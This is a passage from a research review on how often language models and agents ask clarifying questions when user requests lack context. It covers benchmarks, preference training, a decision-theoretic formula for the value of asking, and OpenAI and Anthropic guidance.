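A stronger model did not make Intent-Sim more useful. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 ask for clarification whenever its Intent-Sim entropy exceeded 0.5. They measured the share of conversations in which the model made no wrong assumption and asked no repeated or irrelevant question. Using this rule instead of no strategy changed the share from 31.8% to 29.6% on AmbigQA, from 36.0% to 35.8% on database queries and from 19.9% to 20.6% on chart requests. A different threshold might have worked better.

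Dutta and colleagues also report that models in their conversations repeatedly chose the more prominent option, such as the United States over the United Kingdom or a film over a radio programme, when the user meant the other one. The models also repeatedly ignored time limits such as "as of 2017". If a model is that strongly biased toward one interpretation, its simulated users may be too, and the entropy will be low just when the model should ask.

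### Ten samples that share a blind spot

Suppose a model receives the question about the grandmother in April 2020 and doesn't account for the pandemic. Its clarifying question might be "How far away does she live?", and all ten simulated users might answer that she lives nearby. The entropy is 0, so the system recommends a visit without asking anything. Varying the context fails in the same way if every context on the list is an ordinary weekend. In Hou and colleagues' formula, a context with zero probability adds nothing, however much it would change the answer.

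More samples help only if the model's answers sometimes take the missing context into account. If each sample has a 1% chance of taking the pandemic into account, the chance that ten samples all miss it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. With a hundred samples, the chance is still 37%.

Yadav and colleagues observed this kind of agreement. They asked Gemini 3.1 Pro how much money an investor would receive from selling part of a fund. The answer depended on whether the investor lived in India, because funds withhold tax from people who live abroad. When the researchers removed the investor's country of residence from the profile, the model gave the figure for an Indian resident in all 20 runs and never mentioned that this information was missing. The question would have had the lowest possible score on a measure of spread. The researchers had chosen this model because it failed in earlier trials, so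 the result shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) notes the same limit for factual errors, since a model that keeps repeating one wrong answer looks confident. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that such repeated errors are at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones. Four types of error detection, including some that do not rely on consistency, all had clear difficulty finding them. Detection improved when the researchers added a second model. This could help with missing context if the second model makes different assumptions, but two models trained on similar text may both assume an ordinary weekend.

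Checking a finished answer against its sources may not reveal the gap either, because the answer can be true for the situation the model assumed. Yadav and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, judge answers to vague financial questions, giving it the data and a definition of every field. It still passed 42 of the 52 answers that had picked one interpretation without saying so. The definitions did help it catch mislabeled figures, of which it identified 40 of 44, compared with 23 without them.

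### Checklists and outside sources

A checklist can identify missing context that the model would otherwise overlook. Its items must cover the right things and come from somewhere other than the model's response to the question. Malaviya and colleagues' list of facts that users commonly leave out includes location, age and profession, but not the date or current events, so a system that used only that list could miss a pandemic. Yadav and colleagues' list for financial questions has 14 items, including the country, the person's tax status and the date of the rules.

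A list for everyday questions could have four items. The table applies it to the question about the grandmother, as a constructed example.

| Item | What the system has to establish | Where it can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The question was asked on 11 April 2020 | The system prompt |
| Place | The asker is in England | Account settings or the user |
| Person | Whether the grandmother needs care | The user |
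| Current events | What rules or warnings apply to visits | A search of official advice for that date and place |

The system would run the search for every question of this kind, because a search triggered only by the model's uncertainty would not run when the model failed to detect that information was missing. A search for "current official advice on visiting relatives in England" would be enough to find the lockdown rules, even though it doesn't mention a pandemic.

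In Yadav and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro could look up the investor's profile with a tool. It looked up the important fact in 1 of 10 runs when a tool's description only mentioned that fact, and in all 10 when a required tool field or a one-line checklist asked for it. Such a requirement turns an open question into one with an empty field, like the request for the weather, but it has to name the right fact. When it named unrelated facts, the model still opened the profile but got the question about the investor abroad right in at most one of five runs.

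A model may find a fact and still not use it. In another version of the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro looked up the investor's residence in all 15 runs but repeated a calculator's figure for Indian residents in 14. GPT-4.1 followed a checklist in all 10 runs and got every answer wrong. In five of those runs, it applied a tax rule that India had replaced in July 2024, after the model's training cutoff. Putting the current rule in the prompt corrected all five answers. When a tool calculated the tax under the old rule, the model repeated the outdated result every time, so an outside source helps only if it is up to date.

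Two newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did not need a checklist to look up the relevant facts, and they answered correctly in all 20 runs. However, these tests covered only two financial questions, and the available tools included one for the investor's profile. Its presence may have hinted that the profile mattered, and a question about visiting a grandmother would come without such a hint.

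Checks can also make a model ask unnecessary questions. Yadav and colleagues told a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, to state what the user wanted and what each figure measured before answering questions with poorly labelled data. Its wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53. But it asked the user a question 33 times instead of once, and the number of plainly correct answers fell from 11 to none. Even when the data was complete and clearly labelled, it asked a question in 21 of 53 cases.

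## How often models ask, and why they usually answer

A model can recognize that a question is incomplete and still answer it without asking anything. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested recognition and asking separately on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, of which annotators had marked 575 as ambiguous and 425 as unambiguous. They gave each question to ten models and scored the answers, then asked the same models whether each question was ambiguous. Another model, GPT-5 nano, classified each reply from the first test as an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

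Eight of the ten models recognized between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous. But when asked to answer them, seven of the ten answered more than 95%, and none asked for clarification on more than 5%. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: unambiguous questions | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about unambiguous questions |
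|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

The study's title overstates how well the models recognized ambiguity, because most of them also called many unambiguous questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5 14B could hardly distinguish ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones. After annotators rewrote the ambiguous questions to have a single meaning, GPT-4o still called 65% of them ambiguous. If it had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have done so needlessly for 62% of the unambiguous questions.

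Models asked even fewer questions when they were given retrieved documents. When Su and Cardie added Wikipedia passages, the share of ambiguous questions on which Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. Average accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, so the passages helped the models find an answer, but they could not show which answer the asker wanted. Haiku's requests for clarification also became better targeted, as its rate on unambiguous questions fell from 5.4% to 0.5%.

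The models were old by 2026. There is also some doubt about which models produced the results, because the study's text names Claude 3.5 but one of its tables lists Claude 4.5 versions. The labels, which GPT-5 nano assigned, contain errors. They show that GPT-4.1 answered 99.5% of the ambiguous questions and almost never asked or refused, yet only 91.7% of its replies are labeled as answers without a question or refusal.

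The task may also have discouraged questions, since Su and Cardie asked the models for answers. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, a 2025 study that also used AmbigQA, listed clarifying questions among the actions a model could take, and the model tended to ask too many. A low rate of questions in one set-up therefore doesn't show that a model can't ask.

### Research agents and incomplete questions

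Deep research agents search for information over many steps and then write a long report with citations, so a wrong default assumption can waste all of that work. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines what people leave out of their requests to these agents. Three junior researchers used an agent called DR Tulu for their own work over two weeks, and when an answer fell short, they revised and resubmitted the question.

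This produced 203 pairs of first and final questions. In 176 of them, the final question contained information that the first had lacked:

- **Scope**, such as a period, place or population, was missing from 45% of the 176 first questions.
- **Terminology**, such as the precise name of a technique, was missing from 37%.
- **Preferences**, such as criteria for a comparison or a format for the answer, were missing from 33%.

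About a fifth of the first questions lacked more than one of these. The participants shared only questions that had failed on the first attempt, so the figures do not measure how often researchers' questions are incomplete. Three people are also too few to represent researchers in general.

Wen and colleagues then built a test called UNDERSPEC-DR by removing the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote the questions. It deleted limits of time, place or population to remove scope, and deleted criteria and format requests to remove preferences. It replaced precise terms with general ones, such as "NSAIDs" with "pain relievers", to obscure terminology. Another version of each question combined all the applicable changes. Two of the researchers checked the results. The rewrites resembled real questions. When GPT-4o tried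 to tell them from the participants' own first attempts, it was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, compared with 50% for guessing.

The test includes the pandemic query mentioned earlier, about which regions and countries widely adopted home delivery of antiretroviral therapy, the treatment for HIV, "during the COVID-19 pandemic". The version without scope omits those last words. Someone asking in 2020 might well have omitted them too, and an agent that ignored the date could have reported on delivery schemes from any decade. The study does not give a separate result for this question.

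The test covered three agents: DR Tulu, which uses an 8-billion-parameter model; Tongyi DeepResearch, which uses a 30-billion-parameter model; and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with the same tools as DR Tulu. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each report from 0 to 1 on how well it met the needs expressed in the complete question. These are the averages for ResearchQA, the benchmark with the most questions.

| Agent | Complete question | Scope removed | Terminology obscured | All changes combined |
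|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.791 | 0.615 | 0.565 | 0.294 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.610 | 0.466 | 0.449 | 0.215 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.840 | 0.681 | 0.624 | 0.334 |

On the other two benchmarks, the combined changes cut scores by 26% to 53%. Removing preferences alone lowered scores less, often by too little to distinguish from chance.

Some loss was unavoidable because the scoring used the complete question, so even a perfect researcher would have lost points for guessing a different scope. One question asked about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42, though the report could have been useful to someone else. In other cases the agent recovered the omitted detail. When a question about methotrexate for moderate-to-severe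 eczema no longer included the severity, the report still covered severe cases and kept its perfect score.

The agents' citations were about as accurate as before. GPT-5.4's cited documents supported the claims attached to them 70.9% of the time with complete questions and 68.8% with all the changes combined. For DR Tulu, the figures were 50.5% and 50.9%. Neither difference was statistically significant. (Tongyi DeepResearch doesn't give explicit citations.) Someone checking the sources would therefore find about as many errors as usual, even if the report was about the wrong patients.

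The agents' searches suggest how a default assumption gets into a report. When Wen and colleagues applied all the changes, fewer of the words in the agents' search queries came from the user's question. More of them had not appeared in the question, earlier searches or retrieved documents, so the agents had probably supplied them from their training. The agents also switched between aspects of a topic more often and found more new documents, but they did not use those documents more when choosing the next search.

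### Unaware, Assume and Ask

Wen and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to sort the agents' responses into three categories. In "Unaware" responses, the agent answered with no sign of having noticed a gap. In "Assume" responses, it acknowledged the gap, stated an assumption and answered on that basis. In "Ask" responses, it asked the user a question instead of answering. The model's categories agreed closely with the researchers' on a sample of 192 responses. The table gives the range across the three benchmarks when all the changes were combined.

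| Agent | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

"Unaware" describes what the researchers could observe. An agent in this category might still have called the question incomplete if asked to judge it, as the models in Su and Cardie's study often did.

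The models asked the user questions even less often when only the scope was missing, the category closest to situational context. DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch never asked, and GPT-5.4 asked in 1.7% of runs on one benchmark and never on the other two. DR Tulu's public demo could not continue a conversation, so asking a question there would have been of little use. But GPT-5.4 ran in the same framework and asked far more often when all the changes were combined, so the framework alone doesn't explain why DR Tulu never asked.

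In three of the four kinds of rewritten question, scores fell further in the Assume category, where agents stated an assumption, than in the Unaware category. Stating the assumption may not have caused the larger drop. The agents may have noticed mainly the largest gaps, where any guess was likely to be wrong, and overlooked gaps that they could fill correctly. A fair test would use the same questions and randomly decide whether the agent had to state its assumption. Stating an assumption also lets the reader see and correct a wrong one, but even a fair test would miss this benefit if it scored only how well a report fits the original question.

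### Agents that carry out tasks

Tests of newer models have mostly involved agents that write code or work with files. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made six incomplete versions of each of 48 such tasks. Each version left out or made ambiguous the goal (what to produce), the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints (what the agent must not do). Five models attempted every version in four harnesses, the software that gives a model its context and runs its tools. An attempt succeeded only if the agent finished the original task and obeyed all its constraints, including any removed from the instructions.

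| Instructions | Agent asked | Agent succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 0.0% |

With complete instructions, the agents succeeded 76.5% of the time. Nobody replied to their questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask usually counted as a failure.

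The agents asked most often when the goal was missing and least often when the constraints were missing. It is hard to continue without a goal, but an agent that hasn't been told the constraints can finish the task and break a rule without knowing it. With constraints missing, the agents completed 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with full instructions, but broke a rule every time. A lockdown that the user hasn't mentioned is similar, since a model can plan a visit to a grandmother without running into anything that would prompt it to ask.

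To estimate how much replies could have helped, the researchers replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the average result for the complete version of the task. Success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when constraints were missing, because the agents had rarely asked.

How often a model asked also depended on the harness. In three of the four harnesses, agents asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with incomplete instructions, while in the fourth, NullClaw, they asked in 26.6%. The direction of the difference varied by model. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in another harness, OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, asked in 10.5% in NullClaw and 19.4% in OpenClaw.

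A model that rarely asks on its own can still ask useful questions when its instructions require them. In AM-Bench, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna asked in 6.8% of runs with incomplete instructions. For *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told the same model and eight others to question a simulated client before writing any software. The 100 tasks came from real freelance jobs for which clients had paid at least $4,000. Luna's software passed every test in 6% of tasks without access to the client, 49% after questioning the client, and 75% when Luna received the complete requirements at the start. Its questions therefore closed more than half of the gap between working with incomplete and complete requirements.

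GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, passing 67% of the tasks after questioning the client, and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 60%. Because their instructions required them to ask questions, these results do not show how often either model would have asked unprompted.

Requiring a fixed number of questions can also produce poor ones. *Beyond Correctness*, a 2026 study of agents that write database queries, found that agents often stopped asking before resolving every gap. When the researchers told an agent to ask ten questions, it asked an average of 4.8 that addressed a known ambiguity, 2.9 that did not matter much and 1.8 that the user could not answer.

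Records of real use are more encouraging. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped work on its own, its most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic cautions that some questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed. The records also lack a count of incomplete requests that the agent carried out without asking, which is needed to compare Claude Code with the agents in AM-Bench.

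### A comparison with physicians

Newer models may also have improved on health questions. For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026), physicians wrote replies to a set of typical health conversations. They could take as long as they liked and look things up online, but they could not use AI. A panel of other physicians then compared their replies with those of several models, reviewing 3,500 responses. The panel found that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model then available to free users, made two mistakes less often than both the older models and the physicians: failing to seek needed context and failing to adapt its advice to local healthcare.

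This suggests that the low rates for older models may no longer apply. But OpenAI both built the model and ran the comparison. In its announcement, it didn't report how often the model or the physicians failed to seek context, so a lower failure rate could still be high. It also didn't report how often the model asked for details it did not need.

The written format probably put the physicians at a disadvantage. In a consultation, a doctor can ask "Are you taking any other medicines?" and get an immediate answer. A doctor who can send only one reply may prefer to cover the likely cases, since nobody will respond to a question. The comparison therefore shows that the model wrote better replies by the panel's standards, but not that it would take a patient's history better than a doctor in conversation.

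### Why models answer

The usual explanation for why models seldom ask clarifying questions is based on human ratings. After a model has learned to follow instructions, developers often train it further on people's preferences between replies, which makes the preferred kinds of reply more likely. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, point out that raters normally see a conversation and rank only the next reply. Raters may therefore prefer a complete answer, even one that assumes the wrong situation, to a clarifying question, which helps only after the user has replied. The researchers present this explanation as speculation. Su and Cardie likewise suggest that models learn to hide their recognition of ambiguity when showing it earns no reward, but their experiment did not vary the reward.

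Scoring only one reply can favour a guess. Suppose a question could come from either of two equally likely situations, and a model knows the right answer for each.

| Model's first reply | Expected score after one reply | Expected score after the user responds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers for one situation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Asks which situation applies | 0 | 1 |

If scoring stops after the first reply and doesn't penalize wrong answers, a guess scores better on average than a question whenever it has any chance of being right, even one in a hundred. Real raters judge less crudely, and some may prefer a good question to a bad guess, so researchers need to measure how much raters' preferences discourage questions.

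*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, a 2023 study, tested how models at different stages of training establish understanding, by looking at their clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements of what the user had said. It found no evidence that training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to follow instructions changed how closely its use of these responses matched people's. Further training on preferences made the match worse, and for clarifying questions the correlation between the match and the amount of this training was −0.78. In a separate set of models, a different method of preference training reduced the use of all three by 7% on average.

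This shows that preference training can reduce clarifying questions, at least in small, older models. It does not establish that this happened because raters preferred complete answers, or that the same cause explains why today's commercial models rarely ask. Zhang and colleagues improved small models by basing preferences on the answer the model gave after the user replied to its question, a method covered in the section on training. That result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since the method could work even if the problem had a different cause.

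Benchmarks may also encourage models to answer rather than ask. Wen and colleagues note that developers usually train and test research agents on complete questions, where asking gains nothing. Other benchmarks contain incomplete questions, but if a benchmark accepts only a final answer, a clarifying question scores zero even when the original question was incomplete. A developer who chose between versions of a model by such scores would tend to choose the one that guessed. This inference is plausible, but none of these studies measured the effect by training otherwise identical models with and without incomplete questions.

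Some of the pressure comes from written instructions. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) compared two of the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its chat service. In the newer one, Anthropic tells the model that when a request leaves out minor details, the person usually wants a reasonable attempt right away, not an interview. The two policies are compatible if the model can identify which details are minor.

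## Choosing whether to look up, assume, cover several cases or ask

A missing detail is minor if the model will probably guess it correctly, or if a wrong guess would do little harm. Decision theorists combine the two in the expected value of perfect information. It compares the best single answer a model could give now with the answers it could give once it knew the situation. Subtracting the cost of asking gives

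value of asking = Σₛ P(s) maxₐ U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) U(a, s) − c

P(s) is the probability of situation s, U(a, s) is the value of answer a in that situation, and c is the burden of asking, mainly the user's time. In the first term, the model learns the situation before choosing an answer, while in the second it must choose one answer for every situation.

Suppose someone asks what to take for a swollen, painful knee. Ibuprofen would reduce both the pain and the swelling, while paracetamol would reduce only the pain. But suppose, for illustration, that one in five people who ask this take an anticoagulant. Ibuprofen could make them bleed.

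| Response | No anticoagulant (probability 0.8) | Anticoagulant (probability 0.2) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take ibuprofen" | 10 | −30 | 2 |
| "Take paracetamol" | 2 | 10 | 3.6 |
| "Take ibuprofen, or paracetamol if you are on an anticoagulant" | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Ask, then recommend the right drug | 10 | 10 | 10, minus the cost of asking |

"Take ibuprofen" is the best advice for four out of five askers, but "Take paracetamol" has a higher average value. If the model had to give one of these two answers, it should choose paracetamol, which averages 3.6. Knowing the situation would raise the average to 10, so asking gains 6.4 before subtracting anything for the inconvenience of asking.

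The conditional answer cuts the gain from asking to 2 points. It scores 8 rather than 10 because it takes longer to read and some people will follow the wrong half. If the time and annoyance of a question took more than 2 points off the score, the conditional answer would be better. It becomes less useful as it covers more cases. An answer that covered anticoagulants, pregnancy, kidney disease and stomach ulcers would be harder to use, and people in the study by Bean and colleagues often overlooked a correct suggestion among two or three.

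The model could also state an assumption, such as "Assuming you don't take an anticoagulant, take ibuprofen." This helps only if the people it doesn't fit notice and say so. If a share q of them do, and correcting the model takes them no time or effort, the average value is 2 + 8q. The stated assumption beats the conditional answer when q is 0.9, where its value is 9.2, but not when q is 0.5, where its value is 6.

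Whether to ask depends on the size of the possible harm as well as the uncertainty. Suppose ibuprofen were merely less effective for the second group, with a value of 4 instead of −30. "Take ibuprofen" would then average 8.8, and asking would gain only 1.2. The entropy is 0.72 bits in both versions, so a rule of asking whenever entropy passes a threshold, like the one Dutta and colleagues tried, would give the same result for both.

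A question may also not be worth asking if it checks for something rare. If one asker in a hundred took an anticoagulant and the harm were again −30, "Take ibuprofen" would average 9.6, and asking would add 0.4. But the calculation uses the model's own probabilities, so, like the entropy measures, it misses possibilities the model leaves out. A model that gives no probability to anticoagulant use recommends ibuprofen without asking, and if one asker in five does take an anticoagulant, that advice actually averages 2.

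The formula also assumes that the user's reply is correct. If users reported their medicines correctly only 90% of the time, the gain in the original case would fall from 6.4 to about 5.0. A conditional answer has the same weakness, since users have to know which case applies to them.

### Looking things up first

A model can find some facts without taking up the user's time. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, directs them to fill gaps from context or trusted sources, such as files and the web, and to ask the user only if they are still uncertain. In the formula, a lookup changes P(s). A medication list that includes an anticoagulant settles the question about the knee, but a list without one only makes an anticoagulant less likely, because the list may be old.

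Search works best for public facts that change. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. The good response uses a web search and gives an estimate as of 8 January 2025. The bad one presents the 2022 census figure as current. The user didn't specify a date but clearly meant now, so the model doesn't need to ask.

An account or a device can supply a location. In the study by Bean and colleagues, a location would have been enough to stop a model from giving someone in the UK the Australian emergency number. But the right location depends on the question. The right emergency number depends on where the user currently is, and tax depends on where they live. Advice about visiting a grandmother depends on the rules both where the user lives and where she lives. Someone may also be asking on behalf of a relative abroad, so a location is good evidence about the situation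 but not proof.

A system's memory, the facts it has stored from earlier conversations, can supply details that no public source contains. OpenAI illustrates this with the question "Who's on the roster of the giants?" Without context, the model should ask which of three teams the user means: San Francisco's baseball team, New York's football team or the Yomiuri Giants, who play baseball in Japan. If its memory shows that the user is a San Francisco fan, it should give that team's roster. The example answer also dates the roster to August 2023, so a reader can see how old it is.

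Stored facts also go out of date, as when a pregnancy ends or a patient stops taking a drug, and if a family shares one account, they may describe someone else. A model that relies on such a fact without saying so is making a default assumption, and its source is harder for the user to guess than that of other defaults. Mentioning the fact in the answer ("since you told me in March that you take warfarin") lets the user correct it.

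Memory also creates a privacy risk, which the formula leaves out. When a user answers a question about their medicines, the system needs the answer only for that conversation. If it keeps the answer, other people who use the account may see it, someone may steal it, or the company may later use it for something else. The same records can create both the benefit and the risk. The earlier conversations that let Roy Chowdhury and Garimella identify risky advice also amounted to a list of people's illnesses. Some stored facts are also private information about people who never agreed to have it stored, such as a grandmother whose granddaughter mentioned that she needs care.

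Looking something up can also expose private facts. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user who wants to know about a tax credit has given their income and Social Security number. A web page suggests checking eligibility by putting both into a web address. The model should not open that address, because this would send the number to an unknown site. A search for painkillers that are safe with a particular drug in pregnancy reveals less, but still gives the search provider some information about the user. The model can avoid this by searching for general advice and then applying the private details.

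Documents may help a model interpret a question even if they don't contain the answer. Majurski and Matuszek tested this with questions paired with relevant passages. One model removed the answer from each passage, and another used what remained to rewrite the question more clearly. Various models then answered the rewritten questions without seeing the passages. On biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose from 13.9% to 37.2%. The average gain across all models and datasets was 13 points.

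However, the rewriting model also received the correct answer, as in the experiment by Huang and colleagues on rewritten questions, so the gains probably overstate what background text can do alone. For example, one question asks what kind of lasers use zinc sulfide crystals, and the rewritten version asks which part of the electromagnetic spectrum such lasers operate in. The passage mentions lasers but not the spectrum, so the rewriting model probably inferred from the answer what "kind" meant. Majurski and Matuszek discarded rewrites that a judging model rated as giving away more of the answer than the original question did, but that check could miss such hints.

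On average, rewriting did 13.5 points better than placing the passage before the original question. It had no consistent advantage on Humanity's Last Exam or on questions generated from recent documents. The gain also disappeared when a model had to rewrite the question and answer it in one step. Majurski and Matuszek suggest that the two tasks compete for the model's attention. Another possible reason is that a model taking the test presumably didn't have the correct answer to guide its rewriting.

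They propose that future systems use background text to rewrite a question in several ways and ask the user which version they meant. That would suit the question about lasers better than the one about the knee, because the fact missing from the knee question is about the user.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

If a model is still uncertain after looking things up, OpenAI wants it to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. This is the same comparison as in the formula, but without numbers. Usually the model should attempt the task and mention what further information would help, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task is too ambiguous or difficult to attempt. The document illustrates the policy with pairs of good and bad responses.

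| Request | Response OpenAI wants | Response it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Answer for Rochester, New York, and invite a correction | Asking which Rochester |
| The Giants' roster, with no context | Ask which team | Giving the San Francisco roster |
| A Valentine's card for the user's husband | Ask about tone and shared memories | Writing a generic card |
| What a pill is for, with a blurry photo of the bottle | Ask for the name of the medicine | Guessing that it is ibuprofen, or refusing |
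| Translating Python code to JavaScript, code only | Assume a common environment and name it in a code comment | Asking where the code will run |

The first two requests each contain a name with several possible meanings. They are probably treated differently because Rochester, New York, is much larger than other cities called Rochester, so a guess will usually be right, whereas the Giants could easily be either of two famous American teams. In both cases, the user can correct a wrong guess with little more than another message. A wrong guess about the pill could do enough harm that the model shouldn't guess, even if ibuprofen is the most common painkiller in such bottles.

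A model that can't hold a conversation can still state its assumptions. In the request for code, the developer has asked for nothing but code, perhaps because another program will run it, and a question in plain English would break that program. The model can instead write its assumption in a code comment, which later readers can see and which won't break the program.

OpenAI also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking puts a wrong guess below no answer, unlike scoring that gives zero to both wrong answers and clarifying questions. But the ranking doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than none, which determines how sure a model should be before it guesses. If a wrong answer did three times as much harm as a right one did good, a guess would be worth making only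 when it had more than a 75% chance of being right.

Part of OpenAI's guidance could lead models to ask too few questions. It tells them to assume that users have goals and preferences like those of "an average, reasonable human being" and to avoid trivial questions. The assumption covers only what people want, but a model could easily extend it to their health or circumstances. Kempermann and colleagues found that answers rated safe without a profile scored about two points lower for highly vulnerable clients. A question about medicines may seem trivial for the average user but matter a great deal to the one in five who takes an anticoagulant.

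The guidance on asking also has the lowest level of authority in the document. Developers and users can override it, even implicitly, so a company can build a product that never asks clarifying questions.

These examples come from the 27 October 2025 version of the document, which OpenAI updated on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update added material on teenagers, false or unsupported premises, and models' capabilities and limits, and removed guidance for models that did not reason before answering. The notes list no change to the advice on asking, though they also mention some small edits.

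OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the Model Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models do, and that its production models do not yet fully follow it. That fits with how rarely GPT-5.4 asked about a missing scope in the study by Wen and colleagues. OpenAI says it writes such rules down because a model seldom knows a user's full situation, and because even if the model could work out the right behaviour each time, a written rule makes its responses quicker and more predictable.

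Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* has a similar role for Claude, but Anthropic writes it mainly for the model itself, while OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people. Anthropic uses the constitution in training and intends all its other guidance to be consistent with it, including the instruction about minor details in the system prompt Willison examined. Both companies warn that their models may not always behave as the documents describe, so tests of the models are better evidence of how often they ask than either document is.

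### Agents that act before anyone checks

An agent that buys, sends or deletes things should ask more readily than a chatbot, because it may act on a wrong assumption before anyone sees it. A chatbot's user can read the answer before acting on it.

Suppose that in the knee example asking loses 1 point, so it is worth 9. Stating the assumption is worth 2 + 8q, or 9.2 if nine in ten of the people at risk notice the mistake, so a chatbot should state its assumption and not ask. Now suppose that an agent orders ibuprofen on the same assumption, and the user takes whatever arrives without reading the agent's notes. Then q is 0, stating the assumption is worth only 2, and the agent should ask.

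OpenAI wants agents to agree with the user beforehand on what they may do, what it may cost and when they must stop for approval. In one example, a user asks for a business trip from San Francisco to London, with a hotel near Canary Wharf, and tells the agent to book everything. The agent first replies with a short plan. It assumes non-stop flights, proposes a budget of $4,000, says it will finish booking within 24 hours and asks whether this is right. The user can check all the assumptions in one reply, which takes much less time than answering a separate question about each.

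An agent can also reduce the harm of a wrong guess instead of removing the uncertainty. In another example, a user asks an agent to delete old promotional emails, and the agent offers to archive them instead so that the user can recover any that matter. It also offers to show a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from them. In the formula, a reversible action turns a large loss into a small one, as when the value of ibuprofen for the second group rose from −30 to 4, so the agent has less need to ask.

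OpenAI warns that users who have to confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of confirming everything. Requests for approval then take up the user's time without preventing mistakes. The company therefore lets an agent take steps that a task logically requires, as long as it reports them, but has it ask for approval before steps that the request doesn't clearly imply. An agent may also do preliminary work while it waits for a reply, such as comparing hotels before it knows the budget, as long as it doesn't book one.

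These rules help only with gaps that the agent notices. In tests by Huang, Li and colleagues, agents asked least often when the missing information was a rule they had to obey. An agent booking a train to the grandmother's in April 2020 could have protected the user, even if it didn't think to ask, by searching for travel restrictions before every purchase and buying a refundable ticket.

### Do people mind the questions?

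People seem willing to answer questions about their health. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies at Google in which 163 Americans asked chatbots about their own medical concerns. The first three, interviews with 33 people, shaped Wayfinding AI, a chatbot that asks users for context.

In the first study, eight of ten people preferred a version of the chatbot that asked questions for at least four turns before answering over one that answered immediately. One participant compared it to talking to a doctor. In the second, the chatbot gave longer answers with questions in the middle or at the end, and only one person in ten replied to them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and others thought they were rhetorical. A clarifying question can therefore fail because of where it appears. In the third, the questions appeared in the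 main column and the best answer so far in a second column beside it. Six people preferred this layout and four did not.

The fourth study compared the two-column version with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model Google had developed it from. Each of 130 people used both chatbots in random order, without knowing which was which. They rated each one separately and then compared the two.

| Quality | Rated separately | Compared directly |
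|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Wayfinding AI higher | Preferred Wayfinding AI |
| Relevance of its questions | Wayfinding AI higher | Preferred Wayfinding AI |
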